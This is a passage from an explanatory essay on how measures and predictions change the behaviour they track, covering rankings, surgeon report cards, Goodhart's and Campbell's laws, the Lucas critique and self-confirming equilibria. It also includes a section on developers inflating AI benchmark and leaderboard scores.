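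Biggs suggests reading such results as a lower limit. Participants in experiments often suspect a trick, and a download count on an unfamiliar website should influence people less than a song's place at the top of the national chart.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover. Most people follow the crowd, but some resist and choose what is best. Their choices give others a reason to switch, until the better option takes the lead. An invented example shows that this also depends on how the followers follow. Suppose that 30% of listeners always choose the better of two songs and the other 70% copy. If the copiers divide in the same proportions as the previous round's listeners, the better song's share $x$ changes by

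$$x_{t+1}=0.3+0.7\,x_t.$$

The better song's share rises from a false starting figure of 10% to 37%, then 56%, then 69%, and keeps rising towards 100%. But if every copier picks the leading song, the better song gets 30% in every round and never catches up.

A feed that puts the current leader at the top of the page pushes its viewers towards the second pattern. It may even remove the independent 30%, since nobody can choose a clip buried forty rows down.

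### What teachers expect of pupils

Many studies have looked for self-fulfilling prophecies in school performance. In *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968) proposed that a teacher's expectation of a pupil can bring about the expected result. They picked a few pupils at random, told their teachers that these children had unusual potential, and compared them with their classmates at the end of the school year. Because the selection was random, any reliable difference between the groups comes from what the teachers believed.

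The first results attracted wide press coverage, and many researchers repeated the experiment. Biggs cites a later analysis that pooled the studies using IQ tests. The effect was largest when researchers planted the expectation at the start of the school year. In those studies, the favoured pupils scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others, or about 5 points on the usual IQ scale. That is enough to put 63% of the favoured pupils above the midpoint of the comparison group.

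These experiments show what a false expectation can do but not how often teachers hold one. To find out, researchers followed pupils learning mathematics in Michigan schools and tested whether teachers' expectations predicted later results after allowing for earlier ones. The average effect was again modest. It was much larger for poorer pupils and especially for African American pupils, for whom moving from the lowest expectation to the highest predicted a rise in grade from C to B+. Yet the teachers were no more likely to underestimate Black pupils than white pupils with similar earlier performance. Biggs warns that the same study in the 1950s might have found otherwise.

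The psychologists Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed this literature in 2005 and concluded that the effects are real but usually small. Teachers' expectations mostly agree with test scores and other evidence of past performance, so they predict results largely because they are accurate. The effects also tend to fade in later years instead of building up. Similarly, a feed that correctly predicts what Ruth will watch may have detected a taste she already had. But a small average effect can hide a large one on a particular group, as the Michigan results suggest.

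### When reality corrects a false belief

A false belief is easiest to correct when the people who hold it keep seeing new evidence that the belief cannot alter. For example, teachers mark new work every week, listeners could play a song and hear for themselves that it was good, and the large depositors knew something about the bank's accounts.

In Merton's example of trade unions, white unionists excluded Black workers because they believed them to be natural strikebreakers. The exclusion left many Black workers with few jobs open to them except those of strikers, so every strike seemed to confirm the belief. Black strikebreaking almost disappeared in industries whose unions later admitted Black workers, but nobody could observe this until some union had stopped acting on the belief. Similarly, when a feed rarely shows a clip because it predicts that few people will watch it, nobody can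 tell whether the prediction was wrong until the feed shows the clip to more people.

People may also act before they check because waiting is risky. Biggs notes that a depositor who withdraws her savings needlessly loses little, while one who waits for better information may lose everything. It therefore makes sense for her to run to the bank even if she thinks the rumour is probably false, and better information alone may not stop her. Merton thought that changing institutions would do more than educating people. He noted that an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations around the 1929 crash, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the federal government began to insure deposits. Other banking laws and an economic recovery contributed to that fall. Biggs reports a cleaner comparison from the 1920s, when only some states insured deposits. In those states, insurance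 roughly halved the suspensions caused by runs, though runs caused only a small share of all suspensions.

People can be slow to correct a false belief when acting on it produces apparent proof. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston 50% interest in 45 days and paid the early ones with money from later ones. He had seventeen investors in January and about twenty thousand in July. The payments were real and drew in more investors, but the scheme could last only as long as the new money kept growing.

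A false belief about what somebody wants may never be corrected. An insolvent investment scheme eventually runs out of cash, and a mispriced option eventually costs somebody money. But even if the feed's prediction that Ruth liked talk shows was wrong in January, she does like them by December, so nothing she does from then on will reveal the mistake.

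## How rankings and performance measures change institutions

Schools and hospitals also respond to how others describe them, including in rankings published every year. Social scientists use the term reactivity for cases where people or institutions change their behaviour because they are being measured. The best-known study of reactivity concerns American law schools, which the magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked annually since 1990.

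### What the ranking did to law schools

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder set out their account in the article *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and expanded it in the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). According to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, the book draws on observation and more than 200 in-depth interviews with law students, university deans and other administrators. Espeland and Sauder's *rating the rankings* (2009) describes how some universities greet each year's results with champagne and bonuses, and others with emergency meetings and fear of dismissals. Most educators criticise the rankings' methods and resent their influence, but they can't ignore a change in rank because applicants, alumni and employers respond to it.

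Espeland and Sauder identify two mechanisms. The first is commensuration, which puts different qualities on a single scale. Suppose one school teaches working adults in the evening and another trains future professors. An applicant could once say the two schools were good at different things, but the ranking places one 41st and the other 48th. The formula also determines what counts as better. For years it rewarded spending per student, so a school that taught the same courses more cheaply lost points.

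Ranks also exaggerate small differences. If ten schools have overall scores of 50.0, 50.1 and so on up to 50.9, the school at 50.2 can pass five others by gaining slightly more than half a point, although no student would notice the difference in the teaching.

The second mechanism is Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. If two schools are equally good but an accident of measurement places one higher, applicants with strong test scores will tend to choose that one. The next ranking counts those scores, so the school now deserves its higher place by the formula's standard. The reputation survey can also reinforce past rankings, because U.S. News asks legal academics to rate nearly 200 schools, most of which they hardly know, and some rely on last year's rank. University leaders may also give more money to a school that has risen, and schools reshape themselves to fit the formula's criteria.

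The interviews showed three kinds of effect. One was that schools redirected money, above all towards scholarships for applicants with high scores on the LSAT, the law-school admission test. The formula used the median score, so a school could improve its position by attracting a few more applicants from just above its median, whether or not they needed help with fees. The trade publication Higher Ed Dive gives the test's weight as 12.5% of the rank. It also relays a report that the emphasis on scores reduced Black and Latino enrolment, while more aid went to wealthier white and Asian applicants.

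Schools also changed what their staff did. The formula counted how many graduates had jobs some months after leaving, so careers staff spent time tracking down former students to ask about their employment, which left less time for advising current students.

Finally, schools gamed the figures. Some moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes because the ranking counted only full-time students' scores. U.S. News later began counting part-time students too. Other schools encouraged teachers to take leave in spring because the magazine used the autumn ratio of students to teachers.

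Interviews can show how administrators reason about a ranking, but not how much it changed a school, because a dean may blame the ranking for a decision she would have made anyway. *Strength in Numbers?* (Sauder and Espeland, 2006) compares law schools with business schools. Business schools faced several competing rankings that often disagreed, and none influenced them as strongly as U.S. News influenced law schools. The two professions differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that much of the pressure comes from having a single dominant measure.

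### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People often explain such effects by citing Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised that wording in 1997, in an article about audits of British universities. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had made a narrower point in 1975 about monetary policy. British officials had found a fairly steady statistical relation between interest rates and the amount of money people held, and hoped to use it to control the money supply. The relation broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

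The psychologist Donald Campbell formulated his law in 1976 while writing about the evaluation of social programmes. He held that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, an education project in Texarkana, the authorities paid a contractor according to pupils' gains on standard tests, and the contractor taught the pupils the answers to test questions. Another example was the share of crimes that police solve, which officers could raise by offering a burglar leniency if he also confessed to other people's burglaries.

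Goodhart's remark concerns the measure, which loses the information it used to carry. Campbell's also covers the activity being measured. In his police example, the clear-up rate becomes unreliable, and the burglar also gets a lighter sentence while other burglars go free. Neither law specifies how large the effect is. A measure under pressure may still be informative, as law-school test scores presumably are, and whether using it does more good than harm depends on the case.

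### Gaming and changed standards

A dean who moves weak applicants into a part-time programme to protect the median knows that she hasn't improved the school. Her idea of a good school hasn't changed, and she is manipulating a number that other people rely on.

An admissions officer who rejects a promising older applicant because of his test score acts differently, even if reluctantly. The school changes, since it now has a different student in that seat. But she still thinks the older applicant would have made the better lawyer.

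Her successor may have worked under the ranking for her whole career and may think a good class just means one with a high median score. The measure has then changed what a member of the institution thinks quality is, much as in the designer loop.

All three people help raise the school's rank, so the rank can't be used to tell them apart. If the ranking disappeared, the dean would stop reclassifying students and the admissions officer would admit the older applicant, but her successor would go on choosing by test scores.

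In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland argued that members of law schools partly internalise the ranking, through anxiety about falling and the attraction of rising. Even people who thought the method foolish could feel proud when their school moved up. But Sauder and Espeland also recorded widespread resentment, which is evidence that many educators kept a standard of their own, since they would otherwise have had no reason to object. The interviews therefore give much stronger evidence that rankings changed how people acted than that they changed people's standards.

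### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate from coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery. It added death rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and in November of that year Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons. The states adjusted these "report cards" for how ill the patients were, but a doctor can notice signs of frailty that the states' records miss.

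In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 bypass candidates, 800 fairly healthy and 200 very ill. Surgery kills 1% of the healthy patients and 10% of the ill ones, while 20% of ill patients die if they go without it. If the hospital operates on everyone, 28 people die, and its published death rate is 2.8%. If it turns away 100 of the ill patients, 18 of the 900 it operates on die, and the published rate falls to 2.0%. But 20 of the patients it turned away also die, so total deaths rise from 28 to 38.

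*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this pattern in records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. It compared how care changed in New York and Pennsylvania between 1987 and 1994 with how it changed in other states, which removes nationwide trends and fixed differences between states. It studied patients who received a bypass and, separately, everyone admitted with a heart attack. Surgeons can choose their bypass patients, but a heart attack is an emergency and patients usually stay at the hospital they first reach, so report cards should have little effect on who appears in the heart-attack group.

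The researchers measured how ill patients were by their hospital use in the year before treatment. On that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart-attack patients did not. Heart-attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass, on a base of 13.1%, but the whole increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens an artery with a small balloon.

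Healthier patients gained slightly. Sicker patients had more repeat heart attacks, and their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with an average readmission rate of 9.4% for all heart-attack patients. The evidence on deaths was weaker, with a significant increase among sicker patients in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Hospital spending also rose. The report cards did have one of their intended effects, since more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a stand-in for high quality.

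When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had a bypass, as earlier studies had done, the share who died within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. They attributed this to the shift towards healthier patients. The policy therefore looked like a success by the published measure, even though heart patients as a whole were doing worse.

Only two states in their study had report cards, so any other change there at the same time could affect the estimates, and the data cover at most the first four years of reporting. The harm to sicker patients is also large relative to the measured fall in their treatment, and the researchers suggest that delays and other changes in care, some of them unobserved, explain part of it. But surveys support the claim that surgeons avoided risky patients. In one that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that because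 of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, describe another, in which 66% of New York's cardiac surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a bypass on a high-risk patient than to perform an equally risky operation whose results the state did not publish.

### Evidence that measurement can improve care

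Many studies of public reporting reach a more favourable conclusion. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 27 studies and pooled the ten with enough data on deaths. Public reporting was associated with a 15% lower risk of death, although results varied widely between studies. In New York, the death rate for bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%.

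Some of that improvement would have happened anyway. One study in the review found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% nationwide. The hospitals that began with the worst records improved most, as expected if some had just had an unlucky first year. Selecting healthier patients can also make a state look better than it is. Deaths after angioplasty were much less common in New York than in Michigan, which had no mandatory reporting, but the difference disappeared once researchers adjusted for patients' other illnesses.

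Ontario is a more informative case because it introduced reporting in two stages. Hospitals received their bypass surgery results in confidence between 1994 and 1998, and the results were public from 1999. The adjusted death rate was 29% lower in the confidential period than before reporting began, and it fell faster than elsewhere in Canada. It did not fall further after the results became public. A later randomised trial, cited in *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care for patients* (2018), also found that publishing quality indicators did not significantly improve care for heart attacks or heart failure.

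One possible explanation is that doctors want to do well and will improve when they learn that colleagues get better results. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, used Pennsylvania's report cards to test this, separating surgeons' response to information about their own performance from their response to the profit incentive created by changes in patient demand. The response to information was about four times as large. On this account, the report cards improved care by showing surgeons that they fell short of a standard they already held.

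Whether measurement helps or harms may therefore depend on how easily people can improve the figure without improving the work. Dranove and colleagues proposed reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, which would stop hospitals from improving their records by refusing to operate. Some authorities made a smaller change and stopped counting patients whose hearts were failing to pump enough blood after a heart attack. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors then became less reluctant to treat risky cases, though some high-risk groups may still go without treatment.

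### The law schools change the ranking

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had always ranked first, announced that it would stop supplying data to U.S. News. Harvard did the same that day, and dozens of other schools followed over the next few months. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the ranking formula gave little credit for graduates on public-interest fellowships funded by their school, and that it discouraged schools from admitting and supporting students with little money.

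U.S. News responded in a January 2023 letter to deans, promising to count those fellowships in full, stop rewarding spending per student, and rely less on reputation and more on graduates' results. In the May ranking, the survey of academics fell from 25% of the score to 12.5%, admission test scores fell to 5%, and employment ten months after graduation rose from 14% to 33%.

In this case the schools being ranked changed the ranking. The richest schools had unusual power to do so because readers might not trust a ranking without them, whereas a school in 120th place could have withdrawn with little notice. Even Yale could not leave the ranking altogether, because U.S. News kept ranking every school using public data that the American Bar Association collects. Yale tied with Stanford for first place.

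The schools objected on grounds of public service and fair access, which the formula had largely left out. These standards had therefore survived three decades of ranking, at least as arguments deans could use in public. But deans may have had other motives. The Supreme Court was about to rule on the use of race in admissions, and a school that worried less about its median test score would have more freedom to adapt to the ruling. The new formula gives schools more reason to teach to the bar examination, which graduates must pass to practise law, because results on it make up a quarter of the score.

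### AI benchmarks and leaderboards

An AI benchmark is a standard set of tasks that developers use to compare their models. High scores attract customers, investors and press coverage, so developers have reason to pursue them, much as law schools pursue rank. A score can be misleading if the developer reports results selectively, the model was trained on the test items, or the test is flawed.

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site converts millions of these votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked best. The researchers counted 27 private versions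 from Meta in the lead-up to the release of Llama 4.

Selective reporting can raise a score even when every version is equally good. Suppose chance moves each version's rating by about 10 points up or down (one standard deviation). The best of 27 identical versions will then appear, on average, about 20 points better than it is, even though no votes were falsified, because the developer publishes only the luckiest result. In practice versions differ, so a developer that picks the highest-rated one is partly choosing a better model. A fresh round of votes on the chosen version would show how much of its lead was luck.

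Singh and colleagues also found that access to the Arena's data was very unequal. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30%. In their experiments, training on such data greatly improved results on Arena-style questions. This is close to what Campbell's contractor did, except that a developer learns what kinds of questions visitors ask and what kinds of answers they prefer. The training improves the model if those preferences match what users want elsewhere; otherwise it mainly improves the rating. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and said that private testing was open to every developer.

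OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified involved the other two problems. The benchmark contains 500 real bugs from public software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model's fixes work. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after programmers screened an older set for flawed tasks. In February 2026 it announced that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Its audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. Such a model may reproduce a fix from memory, so its score doesn't show whether it could fix a bug that wasn't in its training data.

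In the audit, OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. The share among the other 362 could be much lower, since OpenAI had picked the problems most likely to be faulty. OpenAI competes on such benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones count. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, which makes the audit harder to dismiss as an excuse.

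Faulty tests would reject correct answers even if no developer had ever tried to raise its score, so they are not an example of reactivity. They lower scores, while training on the problems raises them, so a total score can look reasonable even when both errors are large. Faulty tests can also favor models that were trained on the problems. If a test requires a particular function name that the problem never mentions, a model that works out its own repair will probably fail, while one that remembers the published repair will pass.

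## The Lucas critique: models that fail once policy relies on them

Goodhart noticed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when officials try to use it for control. A year later, in 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas gave a general explanation of such failures in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. An economic model summarises what people do, which depends partly on the policy they expect. A model fitted under one policy can therefore predict well for years and still give the wrong answer when a government uses it to choose a different policy.

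### Parameters that move with the policy

Lucas described the standard practice of his time with one equation:

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,\,x_t,\,\theta,\,\varepsilon_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, such as prices and employment, $x_t$ stands for policy settings and other outside influences, and $\varepsilon_t$ for random shocks. The parameters $\theta$ are numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as how much households spend out of an extra dollar of income. To evaluate a policy, economists put the proposed values of $x$ into the equation and calculated the result without changing $\theta$.

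Lucas objected that $\theta$ reflects the decisions of consumers and firms, who look ahead. He proposed treating a policy as a rule for responding to the state of the economy, with parameters $\lambda$ of its own. The economy then follows

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,\,x_t,\,\theta(\lambda),\,\varepsilon_t).$$

A new rule affects the economy through both the policy settings $x$ and people's changed behaviour, $\theta(\lambda)$. The standard method counted only the effect through $x$.

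One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect by assuming that firms expected any credit to be permanent. A permanent credit makes machines cheaper but gives firms no reason to hurry, while a temporary one also gives them a reason to buy early. If a credit worth $10,000 on a $100,000 machine ends in December, a firm that would have bought in January saves $10,000 by buying a month sooner. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. He calculated that introducing it would raise the stock of equipment firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. For a credit that came and went more often, the ratio approached 7. These ratios are theoretical and assume that firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas thought more realistic delays would probably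 make the ratio somewhat smaller.

Lucas thought economists' short-term forecasts were good, partly because they adjusted their equations whenever recent predictions had missed in the same direction. Such adjustments can keep up with slow changes in $\theta$, but they don't show what $\theta$ would be under a policy that nobody has tried. Similarly, if engineers retrain a model every night on Ruth's viewing, it may predict tomorrow's watch time very well, but they couldn't infer from its accuracy how she would behave under a different feed.

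### An unemployment bargain that disappears

Lucas's most important target was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. *The conquest of American inflation* (Sargent and Söderström, 2000) reports that Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found this pattern in American data in 1960 and suggested that the government could accept more inflation to reduce unemployment.

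Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment $U$ really depends on how far inflation $\pi$ exceeds the rate that people expected, $\pi^e$:

$$U=5-0.5\,(\pi-\pi^e).$$

When inflation surprises nobody, unemployment is 5%, which economists call the natural rate. Surprise inflation lowers unemployment for a while because sellers who see their own prices rise cannot immediately tell that all other prices are rising too.

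| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| The government raises inflation | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| People come to expect it | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| The government reverses course | 6% | 2% | 7% |

Before the policy, inflation varied a little around 2% and people always expected 2%, so an economist who studied that period would find that $U=6-0.5\pi$ fit the data perfectly. At 6% inflation this equation predicts 3% unemployment, which is right until people come to expect 6%. Then the equation that fits is $U=8-0.5\pi$. The 6 looked like a constant, but it was always $5+0.5\pi^e$, and the policy raised it to 8. To keep unemployment at 3%, the government would have to surprise people again with 10% inflation, then with 14%, and so on.

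In Lucas's own model the slope can change too. When the price of bread rises unexpectedly, a baker has to guess whether bread has become more valuable or all prices have gone up. If both kinds of change are equally variable, she should attribute half of the surprise to bread. If the variance of general inflation triples, she should attribute only a quarter to bread, and she will raise output half as much as before. A government that creates erratic inflation to lower unemployment therefore weakens the relation it relies on.

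### What stays fixed when policy changes

Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that policy does not alter, mainly people's tastes and the available technology, and then work out what people would expect under each rule. In the example, the 5 and the 0.5 stay fixed. If the government adopts a rule of 6% inflation every year and people understand it, they will expect 6%, so the surprise is zero and unemployment is 5%. This prediction requires no data from a period of 6% inflation. Economists call such expectations rational, meaning that people's forecasts match the model's predictions, apart from random errors.

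This works only if people understand the rule. When a government changes policy without explanation, people learn about it gradually, and Lucas thought economists could not predict their response in the meantime. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". He argued only that economists cannot evaluate policies that follow no rule, not that fixed rules always work better than an official's judgement.

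Researchers have reached different answers about how far parameters move in practice. Jesper Lindé, in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), simulated an economy in which policy changes altered people's behaviour. He found that the effect was large enough to matter, but that a standard statistical test often missed it in samples as short as those economists have. Glenn Rudebusch, in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005), asked why simple statistical models of the American economy had looked stable even though the central bank had changed how it set interest rates. He concluded that past policy changes were too small to shift the estimates much, even if people looked ahead.

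Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested the remedy in *Dynamic Inconsistencies* (2002), which showed that a class of models with rational expectations predicted sudden movements in the economy that do not appear in the data. They later found that some models of this kind were less stable across policy changes than simpler models that fit past data better. A model built to meet Lucas's argument can therefore still be a poor guide, because its supposedly fixed parameters may be wrong.

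These findings are compatible because the old estimates may be good enough for a small policy change but badly wrong for a large one, and past data may contain few large changes to learn from. Many Keynesian economists also doubted that the critique explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and looked for other causes.

A deeper objection is that policy may change tastes as well as expectations. Lucas expected the combination of tastes and technology behind his Phillips curve to be reasonably stable, at least across economies at a similar level of development. Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets and other economic institutions influence people's values and tastes. Economists call preferences endogenous when the system under study helps form them.

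Bowles later drew on an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at day-care centres in Haifa. Some centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. If the fine had only changed the cost of lateness, removing it should have restored the old behaviour. The experiment cannot easily separate two possible explanations. The parents may have stopped feeling obliged to be punctual, a change in what they valued. They may also have learned from the small fine that the centres did not mind lateness very much, a change in information.

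If tastes respond to policy, part of what Lucas held fixed also belongs in $\theta(\lambda)$. Economists can then try to model how tastes form and treat that process as fixed. This might let them predict again, but they would still have to decide whether to judge a policy by people's old tastes or new ones.

### Rules and discretion

Lucas's remedy still treats a new policy rule as coming from outside the model. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites work showing that this leaves the remedy open to Lucas's own objection, and proposes also modelling how governments choose policy. If governments choose rules for reasons, people can anticipate a new rule and act on it in advance.

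In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Prescott had already put a policymaker into the model. They found that a government that always does what is best in the current situation can do worse than one that binds itself to a rule, even if it knows exactly how the economy works and its goals never change.

Suppose a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, its best response is to pay for dams. Builders can foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. The government could have avoided both the houses and the dams by prohibiting construction. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but if inventors expected the government to allow copying for this reason, they would invent less.

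In the unemployment example, suppose the government dislikes both inflation and unemployment and tries to minimize $U^2+\pi^2$. If people expect inflation of $\pi^e$, its best choice is $\pi=2+0.2\pi^e$. When people expect zero inflation, it chooses 2%, which reduces unemployment to 4%. People then expect 2%, so it chooses 2.4%. When they expect 2.4%, it chooses 2.48%, and inflation eventually settles at 2.5% with unemployment back at 5%. A government that could commit to zero inflation would have the same unemployment and no inflation.

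The problem arises because nothing makes later policymakers consider how their choices affect what people expected earlier. Kydland and Prescott emphasised that such a policymaker need not be stupid, evil or short-sighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, adds that the problem can arise even when all households are identical, so it does not depend on a conflict between groups. One solution Kydland and Prescott proposed was for Congress to set policy by simple rules and let any change take effect only after two years.

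The trap depends on two assumptions that may not hold. Sargent and Söderström point out that a government that aimed for the natural rate of 5%, rather than a lower one, would have no reason to create surprise inflation. They also note that a government that cares enough about the future may keep inflation low to protect its reputation and keep people's trust. However, once reputation matters, the theory allows many outcomes, some worse than 2.5% inflation, and does not predict which will occur.

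Kydland and Prescott also simulated something close to constant retraining. Economists estimate how firms invest, and the government chooses the tax credit that would be best if firms kept investing that way. Firms then respond to the new policy, so the economists re-estimate their behaviour and the government chooses again. In most of the simulations this process settled on a policy, but a simple fixed rule could always do better, usually much better. In one, the first two rounds improved results, but the process ended with worse results than if the government had never varied the credit. In another, the process never settled, and each round produced larger swings in the economy. The simulations used plausible but partly assumed numbers, so they show that repeated re-estimation can go wrong but not how often it does.

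### A government that learns from its own data

Kydland and Prescott's government mistakenly assumes that firms' behaviour is fixed, but the economists correct its estimates after every round. Thomas Sargent studied a government that does not know that expectations shift the Phillips curve, and may never learn this, however much data it collects. It repeatedly re-estimates the curve from the latest figures and sets the inflation rate that looks best, and its choice produces the next figures.

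This process can end in a self-confirming equilibrium. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria* defines this as a situation in which the government fits a possibly wrong model to the data and observes data that confirm it. Sargent's (2008) more formal condition is that the government's model and the true one assign the same probabilities to everything that happens under the policy the government follows, though they may differ about other policies.

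The unemployment example has such an equilibrium. Suppose inflation averages 2.5%, with small accidental variations, and people always expect 2.5%. The data then fit $U=6.25-0.5\pi$. A government that believes this equation and minimises $U^2+\pi^2$ will choose 2.5%, so it keeps producing data that support its belief. It thinks zero inflation would mean 6.25% unemployment, but in the long run unemployment would be 5%.

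A brief experiment would reinforce the government's mistake. If it tried zero inflation for a month while people still expected 2.5%, unemployment would be 6.25%, as its model predicted. The government could discover its error only if it kept inflation at zero until expectations fell.

Sargent and Söderström describe how a government can escape high inflation unintentionally. A government that suspects the economy is changing gives recent data more weight. After a chance run of shocks, it may come to believe that extra inflation raises employment less than it had thought, so it lowers inflation. People then expect lower inflation, unemployment returns to its natural rate, and the government infers from the new data that inflation hardly affects unemployment at all. It lowers inflation further, until it is close to zero. This policy is good, but the belief behind it is also mistaken, because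 surprise inflation still lowers unemployment in the short run. Eventually the government rediscovers this effect and lets inflation rise again. This happened repeatedly in their simulations, whereas a government that weighted all past data equally kept inflation at the high rate.

They offered this as a possible history of the United States, where inflation climbed from the 1960s until Paul Volcker, then head of the central bank, brought it down in the early 1980s. Their evidence is mixed. The model fit American data badly and recommended much less inflation in the 1970s than occurred. They read this as support for the old statistical methods, which would have given sound advice, but it also means that the central bank was not simply following those methods. Sargent, Williams and Zha later estimated that shocks in the 1970s led policymakers to misjudge the trade-off, and that by the 1980s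 policymakers' beliefs had changed enough to account for Volcker's policy.

Other economists give different accounts. Sargent's comment on work by Christina and David Romer describes their view that the central bank had accepted the natural-rate theory by 1970 but misestimated the rate. In the model of *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, the self-confirming equilibrium has low inflation, so a self-confirming belief can accompany a good outcome as well as a bad one. High inflation occurs in the model when policymakers temporarily underestimate both the natural rate and the persistence of inflation.

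Success can also create misleading data. If a doctor treats every fever immediately, she may conclude from her records that fevers are short and harmless. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest*, a lecture based on a 2025 paper by Sargent and Noah Williams, applies this idea to 2021, when American inflation surged and the central bank waited until 2022 to raise interest rates. Decades of prompt action had made inflation look short-lived and only weakly related to how busy the economy was. The lecture simulates two central banks with the same objective. The one that learned from this record also waited, while the one that kept its beliefs from 2000 raised rates above 4% before the real central bank began raising them.

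The simulated rates have a correlation of about 0.95 with the real ones since 1991, but the rule would tend to stay close to them anyway because it starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and penalises large changes. The lecture also mentions a rival explanation, that the slow response came from government borrowing and spending.

### From governments to machines that retrain

Lucas's main point applies to learning systems. Accurate predictions under the current policy don't show what would happen under a different one, and retraining corrects the predictions only after people have responded to the new policy. Kydland and Prescott's simulations also suggest that repeated retraining may settle at a poor result or fail to settle. Machine-learning researchers later studied this problem as a question about fixed points.

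The self-confirming equilibrium also applies to feeds, since a feed that buries a clip never collects the data that could prove it wrong. Sargent notes that mistakes about untried actions matter most when a large agent makes them, because the agent weighs those actions when choosing what to do, and its choice affects everyone else. He also contrasts an economist who studies an economy from outside with people inside it whose decisions change what they are trying to learn. A feed that serves millions of people and the team that runs it are both in the position of the people inside.

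A platform can avoid this problem more easily than a government, which has only one economy and waits months for new figures. The team behind Ruth's feed could show different rankings to thousands of randomly chosen viewers tomorrow. But a week-long test can mislead, as the month of zero inflation did, because it measures people's responses before they have adjusted. It may also miss the effects of giving everyone the new feed, such as video makers changing what they make.

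Lucas's mechanism fits those creators better than it fits Ruth. A creator deciding whether to spend three months on a documentary has to guess how the feed will rank long videos when the documentary is finished, much as a firm guesses whether a tax credit will last. The platform may also face Kydland and Prescott's problem. It could promise to promote documentaries and then, once they exist, earn more by promoting cheaper clips. If creators foresee this, they won't make the documentaries. Announcing a stable ranking rule would make their responses easier to predict, but publishing the formula would also make it easier to game, as the law schools showed.

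Ruth probably has no theory of how the feed will behave next year and just responds to what appears on her page, so solving for her rational expectations would explain little. Lucas's remedy also treats her tastes as fixed, but the feed may change them.

None of these models contains the designer loop. Kydland and Prescott assume an agreed, fixed objective, and Sargent's learning government revises its estimates but never its objective. Their results show that a designer whose standards never change can still end up with bad policies and false beliefs, so a series of bad objectives is not by itself evidence that the machine has changed its designer's standards.

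## Performative prediction: models that change the data they predict

The governments in Sargent's models do not realise how far their own policy shapes the data they study. A forecaster who knows that her forecasts affect the outcome has a different problem, because she must publish a number that will still be right after people react to it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could do this for the economy, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome.

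### A public forecast that can still be right

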